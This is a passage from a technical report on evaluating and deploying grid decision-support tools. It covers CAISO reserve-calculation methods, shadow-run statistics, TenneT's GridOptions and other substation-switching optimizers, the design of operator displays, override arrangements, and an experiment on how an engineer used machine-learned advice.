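Over all hours, the new method saved 143 MW, but coverage fell from 97% to 96%. Shortfalls therefore occurred in 4% of intervals instead of 3%, an increase of a third. (The published figures are rounded, so the true increase could be anything from zero to 80%.) In the evening peak, the new method saved only 36 MW, and the average shortfall was 49 MW larger than under the old method.

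Jeong found that the two methods performed similarly overall and advised CAISO to consider going back to the histogram, which companies in the market could predict more easily. The new method also relied on caps, without which its recommendations ranged from −870,000 MW to 400,000 MW on a grid whose record demand is about 52,000 MW. Engineers running a trial should count how often caps take effect, because the final scores don't show the failures that the caps corrected.

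CAISO had compared the old and new methods before the change. *Flexible Ramping Uncertainty Calculation in the Western Energy Imbalance Market (WEIM)* (Zhou, 2022) reported that the new method had similar coverage and a lower average requirement. But according to Jeong, the errors in the data behind the choice were measured against the wrong time interval. A shadow run scored with the live market's own figures would probably have exposed this mistake.

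In a different use, day-ahead reserve, the method also did better on average than on the hardest days. *Capturing Net Load Uncertainty* (Motley, 2023) presented CAISO's simulation of about 500 days. Over broad periods, the new method matched the histogram's coverage with less reserve, but their coverage differed widely on the days when supply was tightest, and Motley listed extreme heat as a concern. CAISO responded by working towards using the new design on all days except those with extreme weather.

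### Sorting difficult days before knowing how they ended

Engineers should report separate results for storms, holidays, days with several lines out of service, and days with high wind or solar output. They should sort the days using only what people knew when the tool ran, from weather warnings, the calendar, the outage schedule and the renewable forecast. If they instead pick the days with the worst actual shortfalls, they favour whichever method recommends more reserve, because they leave out the days when the extra reserve was wasted.

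CAISO's later defence of its method has this weakness. In *Briefing on mosaic quantile regression analysis*, Motley (2024) told the governing boards that the new method captured uncertainty better at critical times. The plots supporting this claim include only intervals in which the error exceeded at least one method's reserve.

Weather researchers have had the same argument about AI models and record heat. *Beyond the record* (2026) describes an earlier global assessment in which AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) attributes such findings to how the models were tested. The AI models in these studies mostly give a single forecast near the average of the possible outcomes, which seldom reaches a record. A single run of a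 physics-based model sometimes overshoots, which can look like skill if the test scores only record-breaking days.

Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, sets of forecasts that together give probabilities. They set the heat thresholds from 1979–2017 data and scored the probabilities on all days in 2022, whether or not a record was broken. The AI models scored better. Between 39% and 45% of the records lay above every forecast in the raw physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the two AI models. A poor result on extremes can therefore come from the design of the test, though one year of temperatures is weak evidence of how a reserve or switching tool would perform.

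Separating the results also makes each sample smaller. CAISO's new method learned from 180 days, of which only about 51 were weekend days, and its coverage was worse at weekends. Jeong estimated that each weekend estimate depended largely on about five observations, and each weekday estimate on 13. A year in shadow mode contains perhaps ten public holidays. Those days can reveal a blunder, such as treating Christmas Day as a normal working day, but they are too few to detect a 5% difference in accuracy reliably.

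The more results engineers look at, the more likely they are to find one that looks good by chance. If the tool is no better than the existing method and they test 20 conditions at the usual 5% level, they should expect about one false difference. Choosing the best of many settings causes the same problem. Motley's 2023 study covered 130 combinations, and the best of them will usually perform worse on new days than it did in testing. The plan should name the few conditions that will decide the result, and engineers can treat the rest as leads to investigate.

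### How many shortfalls are too many

Suppose a system operator accepts a reserve shortfall in 1% of half-hours. A year has 17,520 half-hours, so the operator should expect about 175 shortfalls. The tool has 210 in its shadow year.

If the errors were independent, the standard deviation of the count would be √(17,520 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 13. The tool had 35 more shortfalls than expected at the target rate, which is more than two and a half standard deviations. A tool that met the target would do this badly in fewer than one year in a hundred, so this would be a clear failure.

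But shortfalls cluster. If a weather front arrives five hours late, wind output may stay below forecast for all ten half-hours. If every episode lasts ten half-hours, the expected 175 shortfalls come from 17 or 18 episodes and the tool's 210 come from 21. Three or four extra episodes could easily be bad luck. This clustering raises the variance tenfold and the standard deviation to about 42, so a tool that met the target would reach 210 in about one year in five.

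The uncertainty also means that a bad tool can look better than it is. With the same clustering, a tool with a true shortfall rate of 1.5% would have about a 15% chance of recording 210 or fewer shortfalls. An excess of 20% would be two standard deviations above the target only after between five and six years of data.

A tenfold increase is plausible. Forecast errors in Jeong's data were autocorrelated, with a correlation of 0.78 between errors 15 minutes apart, 0.4 at one hour and 0.08 at three hours. If this correlation fades at a steady rate, the average error over a long period has eight or nine times the variance it would have if the 15-minute intervals were independent. Day-ahead errors probably persist longer, since one wrong weather forecast can cause errors all day. Extreme errors may cluster differently from ordinary ones, so engineers should count the separate episodes of extreme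 error in their own log as well as the half-hours.

A tool with the right overall rate of shortfalls may still have too many of them in certain conditions. If reserve falls short in 0.5% of half-hours during the calmest nine-tenths of the year and in 5.5% during the windiest tenth, the overall rate is 1%. Engineers therefore have to check calibration, the match between the intended and actual rates, within each of the main conditions.

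### What a clean record proves

The coupler tool's example criteria for automatic mode allowed no recommendation that would have breached a limit. Suppose the tool passes, with no failures in *n* independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with this result.

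This is the rule of three. Drug researchers use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial, and it entered the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

Suppose the system operator wants to show that the tool's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The tool needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, which takes 104 days at one trial every five minutes, or 82 years at one a day. If the tool fails once, it needs about 47,000 trials in total.

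The tool that runs every five minutes has less of an advantage than these figures suggest. The grid hardly changes between runs, so the runs are not independent trials. If ten runs provide only as much information as one independent trial, the 104 days become almost three years. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 runs would also mean about ten failures a year for this tool, but only one in 27 years for the daily tool. A criterion set in failures per year is more useful. A clean record of *T* years then gives an upper bound of 3/*T* failures a year, however often the tool runs, so one clean year can't rule out a rate of nearly three failures a year.

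A clean record is also weak evidence of safety unless someone has searched thoroughly for failures, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out about drug trials. In shadow mode nobody carries out the tool's recommendations, so a dangerous one is recorded as a failure only if a simulation or an engineer recognises it.

Collecting enough evidence about rare conditions from live running would take decades, so it has to come from replayed incidents and simulation. Live running can supply the evidence for ordinary hours, which are plentiful. If severe storms make up 1% of all hours and the tool handles 300 independent storm cases without a failure, its failure rate in storms is probably below 1%. Storms would then add at most about 1 in 10,000 to its overall failure rate. This calculation depends on an accurate simulator and on cases that resemble future storms. The cases must also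 be independent, because 300 variations on one storm would provide little more evidence than a single case.

### Choosing the shadow period

IEA Wind's guide uses a rule of thumb that a comparison needs about 30 independent samples. Weather is typically correlated over three or four days, so collecting that many takes 90 to 120 days. Elsewhere, the guide recommends at least three months of forecasts, and ideally a year. Sweden's system operator, Svenska kraftnät (2019), quotes an EU law that similarly requires the records used to size one kind of reserve to be representative and cover at least one full year.

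Neither document sets a length for shadow runs. Three or four months may be enough to compare typical errors, but a 120-day run starting at the beginning of April would miss winter. A year is a sensible minimum for a tool whose accuracy depends on the weather.

A full year includes every season but may not include a severe storm, so the plan can also require a certain number of events, such as ten separate storms and 20 days with at least two lines out. IEA Wind's *Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions Part 2* (2019) advises organisers to add a test on past data if the trial period is likely to miss the conditions that matter to them. If too few storms come before the final date, engineers can replay data from past storms or treat storms as outside the tool's tested range.

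The same guide recommends fixing the start date, end date and success criteria in advance. Otherwise a team might end the trial during a lucky month, or extend it after an unlucky one until the results improve. The plan also needs a rule for inconclusive results, which are likely when failures are rare. For a tool that could cut off supply, the safest rule is to keep using the existing method under any conditions where the tool has not met its criteria.

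### What no shadow run can show

A shadow run gives engineers only simulated results for the tool's own actions, so they need a live trial to measure how the grid actually responds to them.

Companies in the market may also respond differently once the tool affects their income. In spring 2026 CAISO and the western US utility PacifiCorp ran a new day-ahead market in parallel with the existing one. The trial was good at finding faults. In a presentation on 9 April, CAISO (2026) reported that staff had already fixed an error that had produced a price of more than $1 million. By 13 April CAISO had logged 721 queries and closed 512 (CAISO, 2026).

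The trial predicted costs much less well. Test runs before the launch showed persistently high costs for a new type of reserve, but these did not appear in live operation. In a June market report, CAISO (2026) attributed the high costs to simulations that used limited data instead of real bids. CAISO had also proposed starting with lower settings to keep prices down, which may explain part of the difference. CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *Comments on Day-Ahead Market Enhancements Configurable Parameters Working Group Presentation* (2026) had supported starting with lower settings and advised CAISO to reconsider them once it had real market data. A system operator that lets a tool decide how much reserve to buy should likewise treat the savings from its shadow run as provisional.

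Operators may also change their behaviour. If the tool recommends 400 MW less reserve, they may add 400 MW by hand because the lower level feels too risky, which cancels the saving. Or they may drop their usual margin, which makes the grid less secure than expected from the shadow log. These effects are hard to trace even afterwards. From November 2016 until early 2018, errors in CAISO's reserve calculation caused it to buy too little flexible capacity in many intervals. CAISO Department of Market Monitoring (2018) thought this might have contributed to operators' growing use of manual adjustments to the demand forecast, but concluded that nobody could assess the effect.

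### The case for stopping early

While the trial continues, the system operator remains exposed to the existing method's mistakes, and that method may be unsafe too. CAISO's errors lasted for more than a year in a calculation already in live use. Sometimes the main risk is in the software rather than its accuracy. AEMO replaced its model with a machine-learned one in 2024 mainly because the old one ran on an outside vendor's application. AEMO judged that the new model would not materially change the results, and used a faster consultation process. Where a replacement gives nearly the same results as a fragile existing system, a long trial may do more harm than good.

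An early lead is often luck. If engineers run an ordinary 5% test every week for a year and stop at the first significant result, they will find a difference between two equally good methods nearly one time in three. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) provides confidence sequences, which are ranges for the difference in average score that remain valid however often engineers look and whenever they stop. These ranges are wider than those of a test with a fixed length, so a small advantage takes longer to establish. The method compares average scores during the trial, so it can't show how the tool would perform in a winter the trial hasn't reached.

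A better argument for stopping is that a longer trial may not show whether the tool makes a major blackout more likely, which is what worries people most. Suppose that the tool would save £1 million a week and that a major blackout would cost £5 billion. A year's delay would then cost £52 million in lost savings, but raising the yearly chance of a blackout by one percentage point would cancel out almost all of that saving. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 years without a blackout to show that the yearly chance was below 1%, so the system operator would learn almost nothing about this risk from another six months in shadow mode.

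This justifies a partial switch, using the tool where the trial has provided enough evidence and keeping the existing method for storms and other conditions where the evidence still comes from a few replays. The system operator can also limit how far the tool's recommendation may fall below the existing method's, which reduces the possible loss but gives up part of the saving.

Engineers need much less evidence to stop a run because the tool has failed than to stop because it has succeeded. If it recommends an action that would have cut power to a city, they should end the run and find the cause, even if the tool is performing better on average.

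## Giving operators recommendations they can use

In advisory mode, a recommendation is useless if operators don't understand it or receive it too late, even if it would have worked. The best-documented switching tool at this stage is GridOptions, which TenneT developed with the software company Artelys and Delft University of Technology. It recommends which busbar couplers to open, and for how long, to relieve overloaded lines. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes the first version and explains why TenneT did not deploy it quite as designed.

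### Starting with nine substations

The first version covered part of the Dutch 110 kV grid, in an area where land is cheap and many developers want to connect solar parks. Operators there faced unfamiliar power flows. The main alternative to switching is redispatch, or paying power stations to change their output. Its cost in the Netherlands had risen significantly.

TenneT kept the task small. The tool ran in the evening, when operators check the next day's forecast for overloads and can wait about an hour for advice. It could rearrange nine substations, although *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2025) gives the number as eight. It couldn't disconnect lines or change the output of power stations. At most three couplers could be open at once, and every busbar had to keep at least two lines or transformers.

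A tool that takes an hour is no help in an emergency. But the narrow scope let TenneT calculate the flows for every permitted layout. It probably also helped that the advice concerned a few substations the operators already knew.

### From layouts to plans

GridOptions recommends plans that each give a layout for every hour of the next day. It compares them on five measures: the highest line loading with everything in service, the highest loading after a single failure, how often the layout changes, how many couplers are open, and how much switching each change takes.

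The tool first calculates the flows for every permitted layout in every hour, with everything in service and after each single failure. For speed, it uses the DC approximation, which ignores losses and differences in voltage magnitude, and updates earlier results after an outage or a split instead of solving the whole grid again. It discards any layout in which a single failure would cut off part of the grid.

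This is feasible for layouts but not for plans. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar TenneT dataset, also with at most three open couplers. The dataset has about 252,000 different layouts, with between 19,590 and 39,180 available in any one hour. Choosing any available layout for each of 24 hours gives around 10¹⁰⁶ possible plans.

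The second step, which TenneT calls Tetris selection, therefore keeps only layouts that stay secure for a long time. The program first picks the layout that stays within its limits for the longest stretch of the day. It then finds the hour that the fewest chosen layouts cover, picks the longest-lasting layout available in that hour, and repeats this until every hour has a minimum number of choices.

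In the third step, the program treats each layout in each hour as a point on a map. The distance from a point in one hour to a point in the next is a weighted sum of the five measures, so which plan is best depends on the weights. The best plan is the shortest route through the day, which the program finds with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for such problems.

Suppose that the normal layout, with every coupler closed, overloads a line only between noon and 15:00. One plan is to open a coupler at noon and close it at 15:00, which takes two switching actions and leaves the coupler open for three hours. Another is to open it at midnight and leave it open for 24 hours, which takes one action. If each action adds 5 penalty points and each open hour adds 1, the first plan is better, with 13 points against 29. If each action adds 30 points instead, the second plan is better, with 54 points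 against 63.

Nobody knows the right weights in advance, so the program draws many sets at random and keeps several of the best plans for each. It keeps several because a good compromise can fail to have the lowest weighted sum under any weights. If plan A scores 0 for loading and 10 for switching, plan B scores 10 and 0, and plan C scores 6 and 6, no weights will give C the lowest sum, although some operators would prefer it. The program also adds plans that use one layout all day.

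The fourth step cuts the list to 20 or 30 plans that differ from each other. The program groups plans by the substations they switch, which usually gives four or five groups. From each group it takes the best plan on each measure, the best on average, and a few with the fewest layout changes. Without the grouping, the list could fill with small variations of one plan.

Finally, the tool runs the selected plans through PowerFactory, the commercial simulator that TenneT already uses in operations. PowerFactory calculates the full alternating-current (AC) flows, including voltages, with everything in service and after each failure. This check can catch errors in the approximation, and operators see figures from software that TenneT trusts.

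### Optimization rather than machine learning

None of these steps learns from data. The tool calculates the flows from physics, and the filtering, search and selection are optimization with rules that people wrote. Viebahn and colleagues mention machine learning only as a possible way to speed the tool up later. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) use "AI" in a broad sense when they call GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool in a system operator's control room, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*.

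The difference matters for testing because GridOptions has no training data that could go out of date, and a new substation requires a new grid model but no retraining. Its errors come from the forecasts, the grid model and the shortcuts in the search. The difference matters much less to the operator, because either kind of tool proposes plans that the operator might never have considered, so the lessons about presentation should apply to learned tools too.

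### What the results show

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans could often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. In one example, switching two substations in the morning removed the overloads in every hour but one.

Whether a reduction of this size is enough depends on how heavily the line would otherwise be loaded. If a line would reach 115% of its limit after a failure, a 10% reduction leaves it at 103.5%, which still breaks the N-1 rule, while a 20% reduction brings it down to 92%.

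The comparison with the operators' own plans is harder to assess. Viebahn and colleagues call the improvement significant but give no figures, and they leave a detailed analysis of many congested days to a separate article. They don't say how often operators carried out a recommended plan, how much redispatch this avoided, or whether the tool first ran in shadow mode. The results come from simulations based on forecasts, and they list checking the plans afterwards against the actual state of the grid as future work. The results are good evidence that useful layouts exist in that part of the grid, but weak evidence of how much the tool helped operators.

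### A fixed list instead of new plans every day

The tool was originally designed to produce a new set of plans every evening, but TenneT ran into two problems. The calculations could take unacceptably long, mainly because of the first and last steps. Operators also have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it, so a varied set of new plans each day could have overloaded them.

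In the first deployment, TenneT replaced the daily search with a fixed shortlist of plans. Each evening the tool runs only the final check, simulating these plans with the next day's forecast and displaying the results. Engineers run the search separately on many past days. They update the list about once a month, after going through the new plans with the operators.

Limiting recommendations to a short list of plans gives up some performance, since the best plan for an unusual day may not be on the list. But operators see the same plans repeatedly and can learn when each one works. A short list also makes safety checks easier, because engineers have weeks to study short-circuit currents, protection settings and switching sequences for a few dozen layouts. They couldn't do that work in an evening for layouts they had never seen.

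The fixed list is probably the project's most useful idea for other companies. It relies on congestion following recurring patterns, so a company should record how often no plan on the list works. If this happens often, the list needs more frequent updates or the tool needs a way to suggest exceptions.

### Asking operators why they refuse

An optimizer's recommendations can break any operating rule that its designers left out. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) looked for these missing rules by showing grid layouts to experts at European system operators and asking, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They then turned the answers into constraints for the software.

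Some of these requirements are electrical. A layout must not relieve one line by overloading another, and the voltages on the two sides of an open coupler must not differ too much. Others are practical, such as limiting the number of switching actions and coordinating with neighbouring grids.

This is a good method because people find it easier to object to a particular layout than to list all their requirements from memory. But they can only object to layouts they see, and once the software obeys the new rules, it may produce layouts that are bad in some other way. Engineers should therefore repeat the exercise after each major change.

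Many objections are hard to write as equations. In *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids*, Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues (2026) list 14 constraints on switching and find that their kind of optimizer can directly include only four: current and voltage limits, the same limits on neighbouring grids, keeping the grid connected, and planned outages. The other ten include short-circuit currents, stability, the order of switching, staff availability, and plans for restoring the grid after a blackout.

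Their answer is a prototype that lets an operator correct the optimizer by fixing, editing, adding or forbidding a switching action and then running the optimization again. In a trial on a simulated 12-hour period, the first solution required 76 switching actions and jumped back and forth between two layouts in the later hours. Using either layout throughout those hours made the result at most 0.5% worse. The trial used a test grid of 120 nodes, so it doesn't show whether a busy operator would have time for the editing.

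Engineers also have to decide which refusals should become firm rules. A firm rule is right if the voltage across an open coupler would be too high to close it again safely. But if the operator has just never used the layout before, a rule would restrict the optimizer to familiar layouts. In Germany, for instance, splitting a substation into three parts is less common than splitting it into two, but one optimizer found a three-way split to be the best solution in a real case. For such layouts, a small penalty in the optimization and some training are probably better than a ban.

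### Newer algorithms and similar tools

GridOptions was still limited to a small part of the grid and to day-ahead use when de Jong and colleagues wrote about it in 2025. According to *Grid Security at Scale* (2026), a case study from the open-source foundation LF Energy, TenneT put a platform called ReFlow into production in March. ReFlow performs security calculations at least ten times faster than the previous system. The final check in GridOptions is the same kind of calculation, so ReFlow could make that check faster too.

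Groeneveld and colleagues have also found a better way to search for plans, which divides the day into blocks of hours with the same layout. A plan with at most five changes has at most six blocks, which leaves few enough combinations to try them all. Once the flows for each layout are ready, the method takes less than three minutes to find every plan that no other plan beats on all four measures: loading after a failure, open couplers, layout changes, and hours away from the normal layout.

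They tested it on one very congested day, when a failure in almost any hour would have overloaded the normal layout. The search found 83 different trade-offs. The plan with the lowest loading, about 80%, needed three open couplers and five layout changes. Two open couplers or a single layout change could also prevent overloads, but only if the grid stayed out of its normal layout all day. In 30 minutes, an evolutionary algorithm, which improves plans through random changes, found none of the plans without overloads. The best version found nine of the 83 trade-offs.

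These results depend on the DC approximation and a single day, and Groeneveld and colleagues did not compare their method with GridOptions. The block method also counts each layout change as one, however many switches operators have to move. TenneT would like to include the number of switching operations, but that would require redesigning the method.

Elia Group, the parent company of Belgium's Elia and Germany's 50Hertz, has its own tool, ToOp. Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*, report that planners at two system operators, presumably Elia and 50Hertz, are evaluating it. ToOp also uses an evolutionary algorithm, but runs on graphics processors and keeps the best solution in each of 552 categories, from simple to complex switching. In three minutes it tried 768,064 combinations on one grid and 512,128 on the other.

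The full AC check then rejected most of the proposed solutions. On the second grid, only 16.9% passed. In many cases the calculation found no solution, possibly because the voltage would collapse. About a quarter failed because the overloads were worse than in the approximation. A tool that skipped this check could give operators mostly bad advice.

In Germany, four system operators worked with researchers on a third approach. *InnOpTEM*, the project's final report, describes workshops where planners and control-room operators gave their requirements, not all of which could be included in the software. Donkiewicz, Gaul and Lübbecke (2026), in *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization*, optimized switching and redispatch together. In simulations of 71 past days, this reduced redispatch by about 7% compared with no switching. German operators already switch by hand, so the improvement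 over current practice could be much smaller.

The researchers showed seven selected solutions to staff from the four companies. All seven seemed workable at first sight and passed the AC check, but the operators said that some actions might not be worth the effort, for example because they would have to coordinate with power station staff. Seven chosen examples can't give a reliable acceptance rate, but they show that a feasible recommendation may not be worth following.

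At an LF Energy (2026) conference in September, engineers from 50Hertz and RTE demonstrated software that optimizes switching together with other measures. In a review, NESO counted 13 system operators in Europe, Asia and the United States with partly developed switching tools in operation. But no tool could yet handle line loading, voltage and stability automatically, accurately and at scale, and NESO found that current ones were used only in test environments or for limited control-room support.

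### How many options to show

An operator given a single recommendation can only accept or reject it. GridOptions instead shows several plans with their advantages and disadvantages, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue reduces both blind trust and blanket rejection. Experiments with operators would need to test this. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis written at TenneT, Koster (2025) also favours comparisons, citing earlier research in which operators engaged better with alternatives than with single answers. He points out that operators still can't tell GridOptions what they dislike about a plan.

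Few operators would want to read through 83 trade-offs, or even 30 plans, every evening. A good default might be to show four options: the normal layout, the plan operators would usually choose, the simplest plan that removes the overloads, and the one with the lowest loading. Operators could use a filter to see the rest. GridOptions already includes the normal layout, which operators prefer whenever it is secure, and lets them sort and filter the other options.

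The tool also has to choose between plans that score the same. In Groeneveld and colleagues' study, 164 million plans shared the 83 trade-offs, an average of about two million plans per trade-off. If the software picks one arbitrarily, operators may see a different plan each evening. Picking the plan most similar to one they have used before would be better.

Small differences in score shouldn't decide which plan ranks first either. On one of ToOp's test grids, disconnecting two lines reduced the total overload after failures from 2,637 MW to 918 MW. Splitting two substations as well reduced it only to 905 MW, and the extra 13 MW is barely more than a typical forecast error. Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut expect that operators would choose the simpler plan, but a display that ranks plans only by remaining overload would put the more complex one first.

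### Explaining a plan by its effects

The British reserve model shows how much each input contributed to a figure. For switching, it is more useful to show what the plan would do to the grid, because operators can check this themselves. The GridOptions overview shows the highest loading in each hour, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers, and highlights values above warning thresholds in yellow and red. Operators can then open a table of results for each failure, or a diagram of each substation in the same style as their energy management system. The tool also marks equipment that operators cannot switch remotely.

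If a plan combines switching with redispatch, operators need to see the effect of each. In one German case, two lines would have reached 132% and 130% of their limits after a failure. Opening two couplers reduced the loads to 107% and 110%, and redispatch had to remove the remaining overloads. An operator who saw only the final result might open the couplers and think the problem was solved. Gardner and colleagues therefore recommend showing the flows before any action, after switching, and after all measures, each with the worst single failure. Their prototype can't yet display the failures.

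Explaining each switching action separately can be misleading, because some actions only work together. Donkiewicz and colleagues found 107 synthetic cases in which the best solution used two actions. In 28 of these cases, at least one of the two actions would have raised the cost on its own. An operator who accepts half of such a plan may leave the grid worse off. The screen should mark actions that belong together, show the loading after each step in the intended order, and repeat the security check whenever the operator edits the plan.

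Operators also need to know how much they can rely on the forecast. A plan with a predicted loading of 98% leaves too little margin if the forecast is often wrong by five percentage points. Koster recommends displaying a range of possible outcomes. A simple version would show how high the loading would go if wind or solar output differed from the forecast by a typical amount.

### Getting the advice to operators in time

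The time available to a tool depends on the steps that follow it. Planners in Germany have about 45 minutes to choose a layout, and those in Belgium aim for less than 30, because they must settle the switching before planning most of the redispatch. ToOp's developers therefore limited it to 15 minutes, which leaves 30 minutes for review in Germany and 15 in Belgium. Operators need this time because ToOp doesn't check short-circuit currents or dynamic stability.

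ToOp spends only three of its 15 minutes on the search. Importing the grid data takes seven minutes, and the AC check takes five and partly overlaps with the search. A faster search would therefore save little time. A company that wants quicker advice should first look at its data preparation, some of which it can do before the forecasts arrive.

Advice also goes out of date. A plan from the evening before may no longer be secure at noon if the wind has changed or a line has failed. Each recommendation should show the time of the forecast behind it, and the software should withdraw it or check it again when conditions change. Operators can't compare many options closer to real time, so the coupler tool from the earlier example might show one recommendation and keep a second in reserve.

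### A separate screen or an integrated one

GridOptions has its own web dashboard. This was a sensible way to begin, because TenneT could change the display without touching the energy management system and could remove the dashboard if the trial went badly. But each new tool with its own screen adds to the operator's work. Koster describes a control room where people have to search scattered sources to find a remedy, and Viebahn and colleagues warn that too many screens can reduce operators' situational awareness.

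TenneT is developing Nexus, a single interface for grid security and congestion, according to LF Energy. An integrated screen can save time and show conflicts between tools, such as when a remedy for one problem overloads a line elsewhere.

If an integrated interface shows recommendations in the same colours and symbols as live measurements, an operator could mistake a predicted state for the real one, so recommendations should look clearly different from live data. A fault in the shared interface could also disable several tools at once, so operators should still be able to reach their basic monitoring and switching functions if it fails.

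The most delicate choice is whether to let operators carry out a whole recommendation with a single click. Otherwise they have to re-enter each step in the energy management system, which is slow and invites typing errors but makes them look at each switch before they move it. A reasonable compromise is to transfer the steps automatically and have the operator confirm them one at a time, with a fresh security check before each.

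## Keeping operators able to intervene

To overrule a tool, an operator needs the authority, a control that still works when the tool or its data feed has failed, and enough understanding and time to decide. A company can grant the authority in a written policy, but providing the rest takes equipment, staff and practice. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have competent overseers with the authority and the means to stop them.

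### What an override needs

Operators with formal authority to intervene can still be pressured not to use it. On 23 June 2026, in extreme heat, the frequency of Great Britain's grid left NESO's normal operating range and flows breached several network limits. According to Energy Live News, whistleblowers claim that the grid narrowly avoided a major disruption and that senior people at NESO interfered with both operating decisions and records. NESO disputes that the grid was insecure and says no customer lost supply. Ofgem is examining how NESO handled the heatwave, and a separate legal investigation is considering the allegations. NESO left June's frequency and voltage figures out of its July performance report and is withholding them until both inquiries finish.

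The reported allegations concern managers, not software, but a manager who has promised savings from an AI tool could have a similar motive to discourage overrides. The procedure should therefore name the person on shift who decides whether to accept or override the tool's recommendations. If someone senior to them tells them to accept a recommendation, the log should show who gave the instruction and when. Managers should not be able to edit the log.

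Intervening is simple while a tool only gives advice, because the operator can ignore it. Leyli-abadi and colleagues class GridOptions, TenneT's switching tool, as a system that leaves people in full control. Intervening is harder when a data feed fails. Suppose the coupler tool's measurements freeze at 14:00 with the line at 96% of its limit. At 14:10 the screen still shows 96% and the same recommendation, although the line is now at 103%. To overrule the tool, the operator needs to see that the data is ten minutes old, get a current reading from another source, and switch equipment without going through the tool's server.

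The other route may be a telephone. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025) describes how Nordic system operators activated one type of reserve mainly by phone and were automating the process. A company that automates these calls should keep the phone numbers current and make sure that power stations still have someone to answer. Engineers can test the arrangement in a simulator by cutting the data feed without warning and timing how long an operator takes to notice and to act by the other route.

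How much time operators have to decide depends partly on staffing. In 2024 NESO recruited extra control-room engineers because operators were often passing over batteries that offered cheaper power. In *Answers to your questions*, NESO said in September that new engineers had accepted roles, and in November that it expected them to finish training in early spring. A company that cuts control-room staff because a tool has taken over their work may therefore need months to replace them.

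### Trusting the tool too much, and losing track of the grid

Automation bias can lead an operator to carry out a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the tool raised no warning. Experiments show that trained people are prone to this bias, but most were done in aviation and other fields, so they don't show how often it would happen in a grid control room.

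Something close to the second kind happened before the 2021 split of the European grid, when Croatian operators trusted conventional simulations rather than two hours of alarms. Their trust was reasonable, since the simulations were normally a good guide. Automation bias is hard to train away because this kind of trust is reasonable. An operator who has seen a tool give 500 good answers has good reason to expect another, and checking the next one thoroughly will usually waste time.

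Operators can also lose track of the state of the grid, even if they don't trust the tool at all. An operator who relieves an overload by hand has to find out which lines are out, where the wind is blowing and which power stations can respond, and still knows these things when the next problem arrives. When software relieves the overload, the operator may know only that the warning has gone. If the software then fails, the operator has to build up a picture of the grid while also dealing with the problem. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 how automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the rare, hard cases, for which they now get less practice.

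Svensson adds that operators have to understand the automation as well as the grid. If generation drops suddenly, they must work out whether the cause is a technical fault, a change in the weather or something else, while several automatic processes may already be reacting to it. The experts and operators in her research said the more volatile grid had shifted operators' work from monitoring towards action, but they expected automation to make the work more passive again. These expectations come from experienced people, but they don't measure how much awareness operators lose.

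Experiments on automation in general suggest that failures do more harm when the tool has more authority. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) cites research by Onnasch and colleagues in which errors by the automation had the worst consequences at the highest levels of automation. While the tool is still advisory, a company should therefore measure how well operators cope without it.

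### One engineer, seven emergencies

Researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran one of the few experiments on how people use machine-learned advice in a grid control room. They studied a prototype called ACAT, which recommends how to prevent the overloads or voltage problems that would follow the loss of a line or transformer. ACAT compares the grid's current state with known stable states and works out a series of steps towards one of them. A neural network trained on many simulated cases then checks whether those steps would cause new problems.

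The experiment had one participant, a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems. He had worked for several utilities and knew real-time operation, but he was not a working shift operator. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* and a shorter paper by Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, appear to describe the same sessions, so they count as one result.

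After a day of training in a replica control room, he faced seven emergencies on a 118-node test grid. The researchers rated three as easy, three as medium and one as hard. He dealt with each one both with ACAT's advice on a large screen and without it, on different days, and always had a paper operations manual. The researchers recorded:

- how long he took
- how much he changed on the grid, as a penalty score
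- how far the grid remained outside its limits afterwards
- the variation in time between his heartbeats, which falls as mental effort rises
- his own ratings of workload, and of trust in ACAT or the manual

He often ignored ACAT. In five of the seven emergencies he trusted it less than the manual on every measure, giving ACAT average scores of 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5 and the manual 3.0 to 3.3. He said that interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem himself. ACAT identified places on the grid by number, while operators know substations by name. It also kept recommending that he cut off customers, which operators do only as a last resort. He solved all seven emergencies without doing so. ACAT never suggested switching lines or starting idle power stations.

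He was slower with ACAT in four of the seven, but in three of those four he had used ACAT on his first attempt, when the emergency was new to him. The fourth is stronger evidence against the tool, because he already knew that emergency and still took about 15 minutes with ACAT, compared with 8 without it. However, he made far fewer changes to the grid with ACAT, and his penalty was 182 instead of 369. A repeat run without ACAT had a penalty of 285, so practice probably explains part of the improvement. Overall, the differences in time were not statistically significant. His heartbeat suggested more effort with ACAT in about half the emergencies, although his own workload ratings barely differed.

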